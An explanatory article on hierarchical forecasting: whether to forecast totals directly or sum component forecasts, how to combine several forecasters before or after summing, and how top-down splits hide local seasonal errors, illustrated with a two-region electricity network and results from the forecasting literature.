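# Combining component forecasts before or after summing them: bottom-up, top-down and the order of operations in hierarchical forecasting

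## Totals, parts and the two meanings of aggregation

Hierarchical forecasting deals with totals and the parts that sum to them, such as the sales of a supermarket chain and of each store in it, or a country's electricity demand and that of its regions. A planner can forecast the total directly or forecast the parts and add them, and the two results will usually differ, even though the actual total always equals the sum of its parts. If several people or models have each forecast the parts, the planner also has to combine their forecasts, either before or after adding up the parts.

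This matters mainly because people need forecasts of both the total and its parts. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a retailer that needs a forecast for each product in each store, to decide how much to put on the shelves, and another for the same product at the distribution centre, which serves many stores and must also restock. Brégère and Huard (2020), in *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data*, point out that an electricity supplier needs to forecast overall consumption to manage demand and regional consumption to send power to the right places. Decisions at the two levels depend on each other, so conflicting forecasts are awkward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, explain that such conflicts often arise because regional teams make the local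 forecasts while a central office makes the national one.

### A network with two regions

Suppose a small electricity network has two regions, North and South, and its operator wants to know the load (the power customers draw) at 6 p.m. tomorrow. Each series in the system is called a node, and there are three: the total, North and South. North and South are also called components, or bottom-level nodes, because they are not divided further. Two forecasters, A and B, each predict all three nodes. A forecaster here is any source of forecasts, such as a statistical model, a weather service or a person.

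| Load in megawatts | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 110 | 103 |
| North | 60 | 68 | 62 |
| South | 44 | 40 | 41 |
| North plus South | 104 | 108 | 103 |

The forecasts in the first three rows are base forecasts, meaning that each forecaster predicted each node without regard to the other nodes. A's 100 is also a direct forecast because it comes from a model of the total. But A's regional forecasts add up to 104.

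Forecasts are coherent when the parts add up exactly to the totals. Neither A's forecasts nor B's are coherent, and B's regional forecasts sum to 2 megawatts less than B's own forecast of the total. This can happen without any mistake, because the model of the total is fitted to the history of the total, the model of North is fitted to the history of North, and neither procedure forces the results to agree.

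### The summing matrix

The standard way to write down which nodes add up to which is a summing matrix, usually called $S$. For the two-region network it has three rows, one per node, and two columns, one per component:

$$
\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{Total}} \\ y_{\text{North}} \\ y_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix}
=
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}}_{S}
\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{North}} \\ y_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix}
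$$

The top row of $S$ adds North to South, and the other two rows copy each region across. This equation holds for the actual loads on every evening. Li and colleagues call forecasts coherent when they satisfy the same equation, $\hat{y} = S\hat{b}$, where $\hat{b}$ holds the component forecasts and $\hat{y}$ the forecasts for all nodes. Forecaster A's forecasts are not coherent because $\hat{y}$ is (100, 60, 44) and $S\hat{b}$ is (104, 60, 44), which differ in the first entry.

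The older forecasting methods all get coherence by trusting one level of the hierarchy and deriving the rest from it. OTexts' *Mapping matrices*, a page from an online forecasting textbook, puts them into a single formula,

$$
\tilde{y} = S\,G\,\hat{y},
$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the coherent result and $G$ is a second matrix, which turns the base forecasts for all nodes into forecasts for the components alone. $S$ then adds those up. The methods differ only in $G$:

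$$
G_{\text{bottom-up}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},
\qquad
G_{\text{top-down}} = \begin{bmatrix} p_{\text{North}} & 0 & 0 \\ p_{\text{South}} & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

Bottom-up forecasting predicts every component and sums the forecasts to obtain the total. The first column of its $G$ is all zeros, so it discards the direct forecast of the total, and A's total becomes 104. Top-down forecasting predicts the total and divides it among the nodes by proportions. If North usually takes 60 percent of the load and South 40 percent, A's direct forecast of 100 becomes 60 for North and 40 for South, and A's own forecast of 44 for South is not used.

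Middle-out forecasting starts at an intermediate level. The two-region network has no such level, but it gains one if each region is split into several substations (the sites that step the voltage down for local use), which become the components. A middle-out forecaster predicts North and South, adds the two forecasts to get the total, and divides each region's forecast among its substations by proportions. According to OTexts' *Single level approaches*, this only works in a strict hierarchy, where every node has one parent. Reconciliation, which adjusts base forecasts made at all levels to make them coherent, fits the same formula with fewer zeros in $G$.

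The summing matrix $S$ does not require a strict hierarchy. Brégère and Huard group British households both by region and by consumption profile, which gives two breakdowns of the same total. Each region and each profile then gets its own row in $S$. The entries can also be numbers other than zero and one. In *Forecasting hierarchies*, a bakery predicts its sales of blueberry and chocolate chip muffins because it has to order flour, so the natural entries are the amounts of flour in each kind of muffin. The parts can also be periods of time. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) treats a single series summed at different frequencies, such as months into quarters, as a hierarchy.

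### Electricity grids and grids of cells

Many of these systems are grid-structured, a phrase that covers two rather different things.

One is Britain's electricity network, where power passes from the national transmission network to local distribution networks at grid supply points. These points correspond to North and South in the example. The draft *Energy Forecasting Strategy* of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), open for consultation until 19 December 2025, covers national and local forecasts of supply and demand, from real time to years ahead. A single NESO platform forecasts both national demand and individual grid supply points, and control room teams use its output. NESO also uses the local forecasts to study where the transmission network might run out of capacity. For these studies, it draws boundaries around groups of grid supply points, so it needs subtotals as well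 as the national figure. It forecasts the flow at grid supply points by two independent methods, which correspond to forecasters A and B in the example. One method uses the transmission owners' operational metering, and the other uses the metering data behind market settlement.

The other kind of grid divides a map into cells. *A Unified Model for Spatio-Temporal Prediction Queries with Arbitrary Modifiable Areal Units* (2024) divides a city into small equal cells and groups them into larger ones, for example two by two, then two by two again. Each small cell lies inside exactly one larger cell, so the layers form a strict hierarchy and the summing matrix is easy to write.

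Geographic data do not always add up exactly across levels. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) invited research teams to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict, and 13 teams sent 24 contributions. Teams could forecast by country, by half-degree grid cell (about 55 km across near the equator), or both. Where a cell straddles a border, the grid assigns the whole cell to the country with the largest share of its area, and the cell's count includes every death inside it. The country data instead place each death in the country where it occurred. The cells assigned to a country therefore need not add up to that country's total even in the historical record, and a summing matrix that linked the two would be only approximately right. With data like these, it is useful to check whether the observed counts are coherent before requiring the forecasts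 to be.

### Adding and merging

Forecasters use the word "aggregation" for two different operations, and a good deal of confusion about order starts there.

Aggregation can mean adding different quantities or merging several forecasts of the same quantity. *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting* (2014) uses it in the first sense, where aggregating customers means summing their loads. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) uses it in the second, weighting several forecasts of one country's consumption to produce a single forecast. Both works are about short-term electricity forecasting, so a reader could easily think they study the same thing.

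Sometimes both senses turn up in one place. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a very long review of the field, treat "combining" and "aggregation" as synonyms in their introduction, then use the heading "Forecasting by aggregation" for a part that is largely about hierarchies. Brégère and Huard manage it within an abstract, where "households aggregation" is adding and the "aggregation step" is merging. (Their merging is also broader than usual. The new forecast for each group of households draws on the first-round forecasts for all the groups, so the inputs concern different quantities even though the output concerns one.)

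It is clearer to call the first operation "summing" and the second "combination", which means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one by an average, a weighted average or a median. In the example, summing A's forecasts of 60 for North and 44 for South gives 104, a forecast of a different quantity, their total. Averaging A's 60 and B's 68 for North gives 64, which is still a forecast for North.

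The sentence "the operator aggregated the two forecasters' regional forecasts" can describe two ways of turning four numbers into one. The operator may have averaged the forecasts for each region, getting 64 for North and 42 for South, and then added those averages, which is node-first combination. Or the operator may have added up each forecaster's regional forecasts, getting 104 and 108, and then averaged those totals, which is sum-first combination. Both methods give 106 with a plain average, but they can give different results when the weights differ by region. Someone who thinks of the whole procedure as a single act of "aggregating" is unlikely to notice the choice between them.

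Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, arrange the forecasts in a table with a row for each variable and a column for each source, which they call an expert. The same numbers can be read by column, which gives the "by-expert" organisation, or by row, which gives the "by-variable" one. Node-first combination merges the forecasts in each row and then adds the results, while sum-first combination adds the forecasts in each column and then merges the totals. Real tables often have gaps because different experts cover different variables, a case Girolimetto and Di Fonzo call unbalanced.

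### Four choices that are easy to run together

The choice between node-first and sum-first arises only when there are two or more forecasters to combine, but an operator with one forecaster still has to choose between a direct forecast and a sum of parts. Forecaster A, for example, gives a direct forecast of 100 and regional forecasts that sum to 104. With both forecasters, the direct forecasts average 105 and the summed regional forecasts average 106. Comparing those two averages means comparing a model of the total with models of the parts, which doesn't help the operator decide whether to combine before or after summing.

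Forecasts can be reconciled after or before they are combined, and Girolimetto and Di Fonzo call these two orders combine-then-reconcile and reconcile-then-combine. In the first, the operator averages A's and B's forecasts at all three nodes, which gives 105 for the total, 64 for North and 42 for South. These figures are incoherent, since 64 and 42 make 106, so the operator adjusts them until they add up. In the second, the operator adjusts A's three forecasts until they add up, does the same for B's, and then combines the two sets. This choice is similar to the node-first question, but differs because the direct forecasts of the total now enter the calculation along with the regional ones.

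The remaining choice concerns probability forecasts, which give a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities instead of one number. An operator who wants to be fairly safe against a shortfall might use the 90 percent quantile, the load that demand has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. To get a figure for the network, the operator can add the 90 percent quantiles for North and South, or work out the probability distribution of the summed load and then take its quantile. The second method requires knowing whether North and South tend to have high loads on the same evenings, which cannot be determined from the two regional distributions alone. Coherence also needs a stronger definition for probability forecasts. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (2023) requires the predicted distribution of each total to equal the distribution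 of the sum of its parts, a condition on whole distributions rather than individual quantiles.

### Measuring the errors

To compare any of these procedures, forecasters look at errors. An error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Four quantities summarise errors over many occasions:

- Bias is the average error.
- Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their own average.
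- Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.
- Error covariance is the table of how large forecast errors are and how far they move together across nodes and forecasters.

The error covariance describes whether the forecasts' errors typically cancel or add up. On the evening in the example, A's errors were +2 megawatts for North and −3 for South. They mostly cancelled, so A's summed forecast missed the total by only 1 megawatt. If both errors had been positive, it would have missed by 5. The diagonal of the covariance table holds the variance of each forecast's errors. The other entries are positive for pairs of forecasts that tend to miss in the same direction and negative for pairs that tend to miss in opposite directions. One evening is not enough to estimate these values. A and B together make six base forecasts, so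 even with only two regions, the table has six rows and six columns, with 21 distinct numbers to estimate from past errors.

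## Forecasting the parts and adding them, or forecasting the total directly

When a forecaster adds up forecasts for the parts, the errors in them add up as well. Write $e_i$ for the error at component $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ for its variance, and $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between the errors at components $i$ and $j$. The error of the summed forecast then has variance

$$
\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\Big) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j ,
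$$

which is the sum of the component variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If North and South each have an error variance of 4, the summed forecast has a variance of 8 when their errors are uncorrelated, 0 when the errors always cancel exactly, and 16 when they are always the same.

Errors cancel when load unexpectedly shifts from one region to the other, such as when an engineer switches a street from a North substation to a South one. They add up when the forecasts share a mistake. If the weather service predicts a mild evening and it turns out cold, every regional forecast that relies on that service will be too low.

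A small shared error matters much more in a large network than in a small one. Suppose each substation's forecast has an error variance of 10, so a typical error is about 3.2 megawatts. The table compares a network where all the errors are independent with one where a tenth of each variance comes from an error common to every substation.

| Number of substations | Standard deviation of the summed error (MW), independent errors | Standard deviation (MW), one tenth of variance shared |
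|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 32 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,004 |

The sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of substations, while the load grows with the number itself, so these errors become a smaller percentage of the load as substations are added. The shared error grows as fast as the load. With 100 substations, it accounts for 10 percent of the error variance at each one but 92 percent of the error variance of the total. Bias also grows with the number of substations, so if the forecast for each of the 100 is half a megawatt too low, their sum is 50 megawatts too low.

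A cold evening that nobody foresaw raises the actual total by the same number of megawatts whichever method the forecaster used, so the direct forecast misses it too. Positive correlation between the component errors is therefore not enough reason to reject bottom-up forecasting. The choice depends on which errors one method could have avoided and the other could not, and that depends on the information that goes into each.

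### What goes into each forecast

Economists have long argued about whether to forecast the parts or the total. In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued that aggregation is not necessarily bad, because nobody specifies the equations for the components perfectly and adding them up can cancel some of the mistakes. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, calls the article "brilliant and provocative" and quotes Robert Solow's remark that it went against one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices", the belief in disaggregation.

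Helmut Lütkepohl's work, from 1984 onwards, put the question in terms of forecast errors. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables*, surveys the classical results along with the complications that invalidate them. The results concern three kinds of forecast:

- a direct forecast that uses only the past values of the total;
- a sum of single-series forecasts, each of which uses only the past values of its own component;
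- a forecast from a joint model, which uses the past values of all the components together.

In practice, "bottom-up" nearly always means summing forecasts made separately for each component series, but the theorem cited in its favour is about a joint model of the components. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, states that if the forecaster knows the true model and its parameters, the joint model's mean squared error for the total is never larger than that of the direct forecast, at any horizon.

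The proof is short, and Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, set it out in terms of information. The best forecast, in the sense of mean squared error, is the expected value of the total given what the forecaster knows. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best forecast that uses every component's history, and let $w$ be the difference between that forecast and the best one that uses the total's history alone. The direct forecast's error is $\nu + w$. Nothing in the component histories can predict $\nu$, and $w$ depends only on those histories, so the two are uncorrelated and

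$$
E[(\nu+w)^2] = E[\nu^2] + E[w^2] \;\ge\; E[\nu^2].
$$

The direct forecast pays the extra $E[w^2]$ for ignoring the detail.

With a joint model, forecasting the parts and adding them gives the same result as forecasting the total directly, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values when all of them use the same information. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) use this in *Hierarchical forecasting* to show that such forecasts are coherent without adjustment.

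A sum of single-series forecasts has no such guarantee. The forecast for North uses North's history and the forecast for South uses South's, so their sum is not the expected value of the total given any single set of information. The theorem doesn't apply, and the sum can be better or worse than the direct forecast. But if each component's own history predicts it as well as all the histories together, the single-series forecasts are the same as the joint model's, and their sum is the best possible forecast of the total.

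### Two networks worked through

Forecasting the parts and adding them works better in one of two small constructed networks, and forecasting the total directly works better in the other. In both, "load" means the deviation from the usual 6 p.m. load, in megawatts, and the forecaster knows the true parameters and predicts one evening ahead.

**Independent regions.** In this network, 90 percent of North's deviation tonight carries over to tomorrow, plus a new random shock $a_t$ of variance 1. South's deviation is a new random shock $b_t$ of variance 1 every evening, with no carry-over. The autoregressive coefficient is therefore 0.9 for North and 0 for South. The two regions are independent.

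In bottom-up forecasting, the forecast for North is 0.9 times tonight's deviation and the forecast for South is zero. The errors are $a_t$ and $b_t$, so the summed forecast has an error variance of $1 + 1 = 2.00$.

The direct forecast takes more work. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous total from the current one gives

$$
T_t - 0.9\,T_{t-1} = a_t + b_t - 0.9\,b_{t-1}.
$$

The right-hand side has variance $1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81$ and a covariance of $-0.9$ with its own previous value. Someone who has only the total cannot separate $a$ from $b$, and has to describe the same pattern with a single series of one-step errors $u_t$, in the form $u_t - \theta u_{t-1}$. Matching the variance and the covariance requires $\sigma_u^2(1+\theta^2) = 2.81$ and $\sigma_u^2\theta = 0.9$, so

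$$
\sigma_u^2 = \frac{2.81 + \sqrt{2.81^2 - 4(0.9)^2}}{2} \approx 2.48, \qquad \theta \approx 0.36 .
$$

The direct forecast's error variance is thus about 24 percent higher than bottom-up's. This is because a total 3 megawatts above normal could come from 3 extra megawatts in North, most of which will still be there tomorrow, or from 3 in South, none of which will. The best direct forecast compromises by putting a weight of about 0.54 on the latest total.

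**Switched load.** Here both regions share a persistent part $s_t$, with a coefficient of 0.9 and shocks $a_t$ of variance 1. A block of load $n_t$ also moves at random between them. It is white noise with a variance of 10, so its past values don't help predict its future ones. North's load is $s_t + n_t$ and South's is $s_t - n_t$.

In the total, $n_t$ cancels, leaving $2s_t$. The direct forecast is 0.9 times the latest total, and its error is $2a_t$, which has a variance of 4.0.

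North's history on its own is mostly noise. The same matching as before, now with variance $1 + 10 + 8.1 = 19.1$ and covariance $-9$, gives an error variance of about 12.74 and $\theta \approx 0.71$. The best forecast from North's history therefore puts a weight of only $0.9 - 0.71 = 0.19$ on the latest evening and spreads the rest over earlier ones. South's forecast uses the same weights. Adding the two forecasts removes $n_t$ completely, but the weights remain, and they are far too cautious for a total that has no noise in it. The error of the sum is

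$$
2\,(a_t + \theta a_{t-1} + \theta^2 a_{t-2} + \dots), \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{4}{1-\theta^2} \approx 7.98 .
$$

For example, if the total has been at its usual level and then jumps to 10 megawatts above it, the direct forecast for the next evening is 9 megawatts above the usual level, while the summed forecast is about 1.9 megawatts above it.

| One-step error variance for the total | Direct | Summed single-series forecasts | Joint model |
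|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regions | 2.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Switched load | 4.00 | 7.98 | 4.00 |

The switched-load network also shows how the covariance formula can mislead. The errors for North and South have a correlation of about −0.69, so the formula subtracts 17.5 from the summed component variances of 25.5. The result, 8.0, is still twice the error variance of the direct forecast. A forecaster who checked only whether the regional errors offset each other would have concluded that bottom-up was working well.

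Gaps this large are probably unusual. Nguyen and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a hidden factor with a coefficient of 0.6 drives two components that also have independent noise. Forecasting the total from its own history gives an error variance of 4.99, and forecasting each component from its own history gives 1.8. With their parameters, the calculation above gives an error variance of about 5.04 for the summed forecasts, which is one percent higher than for the direct forecast.

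The gap also shrinks at longer horizons. If a series always returns to a fixed mean, every sensible forecast approaches that mean as the horizon grows, and Lütkepohl shows that the mean squared errors of the joint and direct forecasts converge. In the network with independent regions, the advantage of bottom-up falls from 24 percent one evening ahead to less than one percent twelve evenings ahead (5.84 against 5.89). Component detail can still help at long horizons when series wander without returning to a mean, as many economic series do.

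### When the methods tie

Sometimes the choice makes no difference. Exponential smoothing, a common method in business forecasting, adds a fixed fraction of the last error to the last forecast. Suppose that fraction is 0.25, the last forecasts were 60 for North and 40 for South, and the outcomes were 64 and 39. The new forecasts are 61 and 39.75, which add up to 100.75. Smoothing the total instead, from a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 103, also gives 100.75. This happens with any data, because the same weights apply to the same past values whether we smooth or add first.

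Widiarta, Viswanathan and Piplani proved a result of this kind in 2009 for components that each depend on the current shock and a fixed share of the previous one. When that share is the same for every component and the forecaster smooths optimally, bottom-up and direct forecasts of the total do equally well. Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues extended this to demand that drifts over time in *Non-stationary Demand Forecasting by Cross-Sectional Aggregation* (2015). They proved that both methods have the same error variance, given by the formula at the start of this section, which includes the covariances. The covariances therefore don't favour either method when the components behave alike.

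Lütkepohl's conditions are similar. For independent components, the joint and direct forecasts are identical only if all the components have the same pattern of correlation over time. In the network with independent regions, if South also had a coefficient of 0.9, the total would be a simple series with that coefficient, and both methods would have an error variance of 2. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2009), in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?*, point out that forecasts don't have to be identical to be equally accurate, since they can differ from day to day and still have the same mean squared error. In later work on exponential smoothing, Sbrana and Silvestrini (2013), in *Forecasting aggregate demand*, allow the components to influence each other. They derive the exact condition for equal accuracy and find that it can hold even when the components have different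 parameters. When it doesn't hold, the parameters determine which method is more accurate.

To test components that behave differently, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues simulated two products over 1,000 periods, fitted the smoothing on the first 700 and tested it on the last 300. Bottom-up usually won or tied. When the two products' shocks had a strong negative correlation, they reported that bottom-up's advantage reached 500 percent, presumably relative to its own variance, since a variance cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The direct forecast won, by up to 15 percent, only when the correlation was strongly positive and the products' parameters were large and of opposite sign.

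The direct forecast's advantage in the simulations seems to come from a cap on the smoothing fraction rather than from positive correlation. Demand for each product changes from one period to the next by $\varepsilon_t - \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$, and the best smoothing fraction is $1-\theta$. When $\theta$ is −0.9, the best fraction is 1.9, but the fitting procedure capped it at 0.99. For one product with $\theta = -0.9$ and another with $\theta = 0.9$, with shocks of variance 1 and correlation 0.9 and the cap rounded to 1, the bottom-up error variance is 4.61. The direct one is 3.96, which is 14 percent lower and close to the largest gain in the simulations. Without the cap, the bottom-up variance would be 3.80, lower than the direct one. The direct forecast did better because one of the component models was badly wrong, which is the situation Grunfeld and Griliches had in mind.

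### Adding component data to a model of the total

Hendry and Hubrich propose forecasting the total directly, but with past values of the components included in the model. This lets forecasters use the information in the components without having to model each one separately and add up the forecasts.

For the network with independent regions, such a model is

$$
\hat{T}_{t+1} = 0.9\,T_t - 0.9\,\text{South}_t .
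$$

The extra term removes South's load from the carried-over part of the total, leaving 0.9 times North's load. The error variance falls from 2.48 to 2.00, the same as the joint model's. In the switched-load network, South's history would get a coefficient of zero because the total already contains everything useful for the forecast.

The general version shows which components are worth including. Suppose that each component enters the total with weight $\omega_i$, that a one-unit rise in it today raises tomorrow's total by $\phi_i$, and that the total on average carries over a fraction $\kappa$ of its value. Then the extra coefficient on component $i$ is

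$$
\phi_i - \kappa\,\omega_i .
$$

A component adds information to a forecast of the total only if its effect on tomorrow's total differs from what its share of today's total would suggest. A small region with unusual dynamics may therefore be worth including even when a large region that behaves like the rest of the network can be left out.

This approach also suits totals whose weights change. The European Union's unemployment rate, for example, is an average of national rates weighted by the changing size of each country's workforce. A bottom-up forecaster has to predict the weights as well as the rates. A model of the total that includes component data doesn't need future weights, though its coefficients may go out of date as the weights change. If the weights are fixed, the forecaster has to leave out at least one component, because the total can be calculated exactly from its components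 and a model that includes the total and all of them has no unique solution.

### Estimating the model from limited data

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster knows the parameters. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them, and a joint model can have many. A model of the total that uses its last four values has five coefficients, counting the constant. A joint model of the total and five components that uses the last four values of each has 25 coefficients in each of its six equations, or 150 altogether.

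Lütkepohl simulated this trade-off with five independent components whose weights in the total varied slightly over time. Each design had 5,000 repetitions, most of them with 100 observations, which is a typical amount for economic data. The designs differed in how much the components resembled each other:

- When all five had a coefficient of 0.8, the component data had almost nothing to offer, and each extra component made the forecast worse. With 250 observations the losses were much smaller.
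- When the coefficients ranged from 0.95 down to 0.3, component data helped one step ahead in models with a single past value of each series, and two components worked best. In models with four past values, anything beyond one component gave worse results than the total's own history.
- When the coefficients were 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the gains were substantial. Even the largest model, with all five components and four past values, beat the direct forecast one step ahead. At six steps there was little left to gain.

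So estimation error is a reason to use simpler models, but the detail becomes more useful when the components differ strongly. When the data series are short, a couple of well-chosen components seem to provide most of the benefit. Hendry and Hubrich therefore treat this as a model selection problem, in which the forecaster either tests which components improve the forecast and drops the rest, or compresses all of them into one or two summary series called factors.

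Separate single-series models avoid most of this burden because each has only a few coefficients, but they lose the links between components and can still do worse than a direct forecast. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues report that Lütkepohl found in 1984 that the direct forecast outperformed the sum of component forecasts once the models had to be chosen and estimated from the data.

Forecasters can also test whether component detail is worth using before they commit to it. *Forecasting an aggregate of cointegrated disaggregates* (2000) covers components that drift but keep a stable long-run relationship, as prices in neighbouring regions might. It gives the conditions under which a joint model of the components and a model of the total produce equal forecasts, and a test of those conditions. In simulations, whether a model met the conditions was closely related to how well it forecast new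 data.

### Wrong models, breaks and awkward components

Model misspecification can favour either approach. If the component models are wrong in different directions, their errors may cancel in the sum, and a direct model of the total can avoid those errors altogether. If the model of the total is wrong because it combines parts that behave quite differently, forecasting the parts separately helps.

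Bottom-up forecasting probably suffers most when every component model leaves out the same common influence. In the example of the 100 substations, suppose temperature accounts for the shared tenth of each error variance. An analyst working on one substation at a time could reasonably leave temperature out of the model because it explains so little. But the omission would account for 92 percent of the error variance in the total, so an analyst modelling the total directly would be unlikely to miss it. This is a reason to choose common inputs, such as weather and holidays, for the whole network even when the forecasts are local.

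A structural break is a lasting change in how a series behaves. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, find that such a shift in parameters at the moment of forecasting changes the absolute accuracy of the methods but not their relative accuracy. If a factory in South closes overnight and demand falls by 30 megawatts, the bottom-up and direct forecasts for the next day both miss that drop.

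The two methods can give different totals later, as the forecasts adjust. If engineers permanently move 5 megawatts of load from North to South, the total doesn't change, so the direct forecast is unaffected. The bottom-up forecast is also unaffected on the first evening, because North's forecast is 5 megawatts too high and South's is 5 too low. But if the forecaster smooths North with a fraction of 0.5 and South with 0.1, North's next forecast falls by 2.5 megawatts while South's rises by only 0.5, so the sum is 2 megawatts too low. Changes that move load between components therefore favour the direct forecast. Hendry and Hubrich reach much the same view in their earlier paper, where a model of the total alone is more robust when weights, component coefficients or correlations among components shift. A known change confined to one component favours bottom-up, because a forecaster who knows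 that the factory has closed can correct South's forecast and leave North's alone.

Shared shocks are a common explanation for poor bottom-up results. Hendry and Hubrich, for instance, say that summed component forecasts of euro-area inflation did poorly a year ahead partly because surprises hit several price components in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel. This explains the large summed error but not, by itself, why the direct forecast did better, since the same surprises hit overall inflation. The surprises would explain that gap only if the component models also responded to them less well than the model of the total did. Hendry and Hubrich's other explanation, that some components were very hard to forecast, seems more likely to account for the difference.

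Components at the bottom of a hierarchy are often hard to forecast. When trend and seasonality are plain in the total but almost invisible in a single product's sales, the direct forecast has the advantage. Random errors in the component forecasts average out over many components, but systematic errors don't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* that irregular series are prone to systematic errors.

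This problem can be severe when demand is intermittent, meaning that most days have no sales. If a shop has 1,000 products that each sell one unit every ten days on average, the forecast with the smallest average absolute error for each product is the median, which is zero. Adding those forecasts gives a total of zero, while the shop sells about 100 units a day. Forecasting the mean of 0.1 for each product corrects the total, even though no product ever sells 0.1 units in a day. Forecasting the total directly also avoids the problem, but it doesn't help the shop decide which products to restock.

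## Dividing a total among its parts and what happens to local variation

A shop with a good forecast of its total sales still has to decide how much of each product to order. Top-down forecasting gets the local figures from the total in three steps. The forecaster predicts the total, chooses a proportion $p_j$ for each component so that the proportions sum to one, and multiplies:

$$
\tilde{y}_j = p_j\,\hat{y}_{\text{Total}} .
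$$

The main attraction of dividing a total forecast among its parts is that it saves work. Gross and Sohl (1990), in *Disaggregation Methods to Expedite Product Line Forecasting*, studied it as a way to avoid forecasting every item in a product line separately. A company with 1,000 products needs only one forecasting model, plus 1,000 proportions that it can calculate from past sales. But the proportions are then the only source of information about individual products, so the accuracy of each product's forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster chooses them.

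### Choosing the proportions

Gross and Sohl tried 21 ways of dividing a total, according to Abolghasemi, Hyndman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning applications in time series hierarchical forecasting*, and two simple ones gave reasonable forecasts for individual items. Both use historical shares. If $y_{j,t}$ is the value of component $j$ in period $t$, $y_t$ is the total, and there are $n$ past periods, they are

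$$
p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{y_{j,t}}{y_t}
\quad\text{(average of historical ratios)},
\qquad
p_j = \frac{\sum_{t} y_{j,t}}{\sum_{t} y_t}
\quad\text{(ratio of historical averages)}.
$$

The two formulas can give quite different answers. Suppose North took 40 of 50 megawatts on one evening and 60 of 150 on another. Its shares were 80 and 40 percent, so the average of the ratios is 60 percent. The ratio of the averages is 100 out of 200, or 50 percent, because the busy evening counts for more. The average of the ratios is also undefined if the total is ever zero, which can happen with slow-selling products.

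Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman (2007), in *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism*, proposed taking the proportions from forecasts instead of history. The forecaster makes a base forecast for every node and gives each component its share of the summed component forecasts:

$$
p_j = \frac{\hat{y}_j}{\sum_i \hat{y}_i}.
$$

Forecaster A predicted 60 megawatts for North and 44 for South, but 100 for the total. North's forecast proportion is 60/104, so North gets 57.7 megawatts and South gets 42.3. If there are more levels, the forecaster repeats the division at each node on the way down. If A's forecasts for North's two substations were 35 and 27, the first would get 35/62 of North's 57.7 megawatts, or 32.6. The substation's share of the total is the product of the shares along its branch.

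Forecast proportions can follow changes in the regions' relative sizes, and OTexts reports that they tend to work better than the other top-down methods. However, they lose most of the reduction in work that top-down forecasting offers, because every node again needs its own forecast. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) shows that forecast proportions are a limiting case of reconciliation that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. They result when reconciliation overwhelmingly penalizes changes at upper levels and penalizes a change to a large forecast less than an equal change to a small one.

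### Regions with opposite seasons

Suppose North's load peaks in winter because of heating and South's peaks in summer because of air conditioning. The forecaster predicts the total perfectly and splits it in proportion to the regions' historical averages, 60 percent to North and 40 percent to South.

| Load in megawatts | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, forecast and outcome | 110 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
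| North, outcome | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| North, top-down forecast | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| South, outcome | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| South, top-down forecast | 44 | 40 | 36 | 40 |

The forecasts add up to the total in every season, but the winter forecast for North is 14 megawatts too low and the summer one is 14 too high. South's forecast peaks in the wrong season because it copies the total's seasonal pattern. If the line into South could carry only 45 megawatts, the operator would get no warning of the summer overload. Kahn (1998), in *Revisiting Top-Down Versus Bottom-Up Forecasting*, makes this criticism of top-down forecasting, which assumes that one seasonal pattern fits every level.

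These mistakes never show up in the total. If $s_j$ is the share that component $j$ actually takes, its error is

$$
y_j - p_j\hat{y}_{\text{Total}} \;=\; p_j\,(y_{\text{Total}}-\hat{y}_{\text{Total}}) \;+\; (s_j-p_j)\,y_{\text{Total}} .
$$

The first term is the component's portion of the error in the total. The second comes from using the wrong share, and it sums to zero over the components because the actual shares and the proportions both sum to one. So a forecaster who checks only the total can't detect a bad split.

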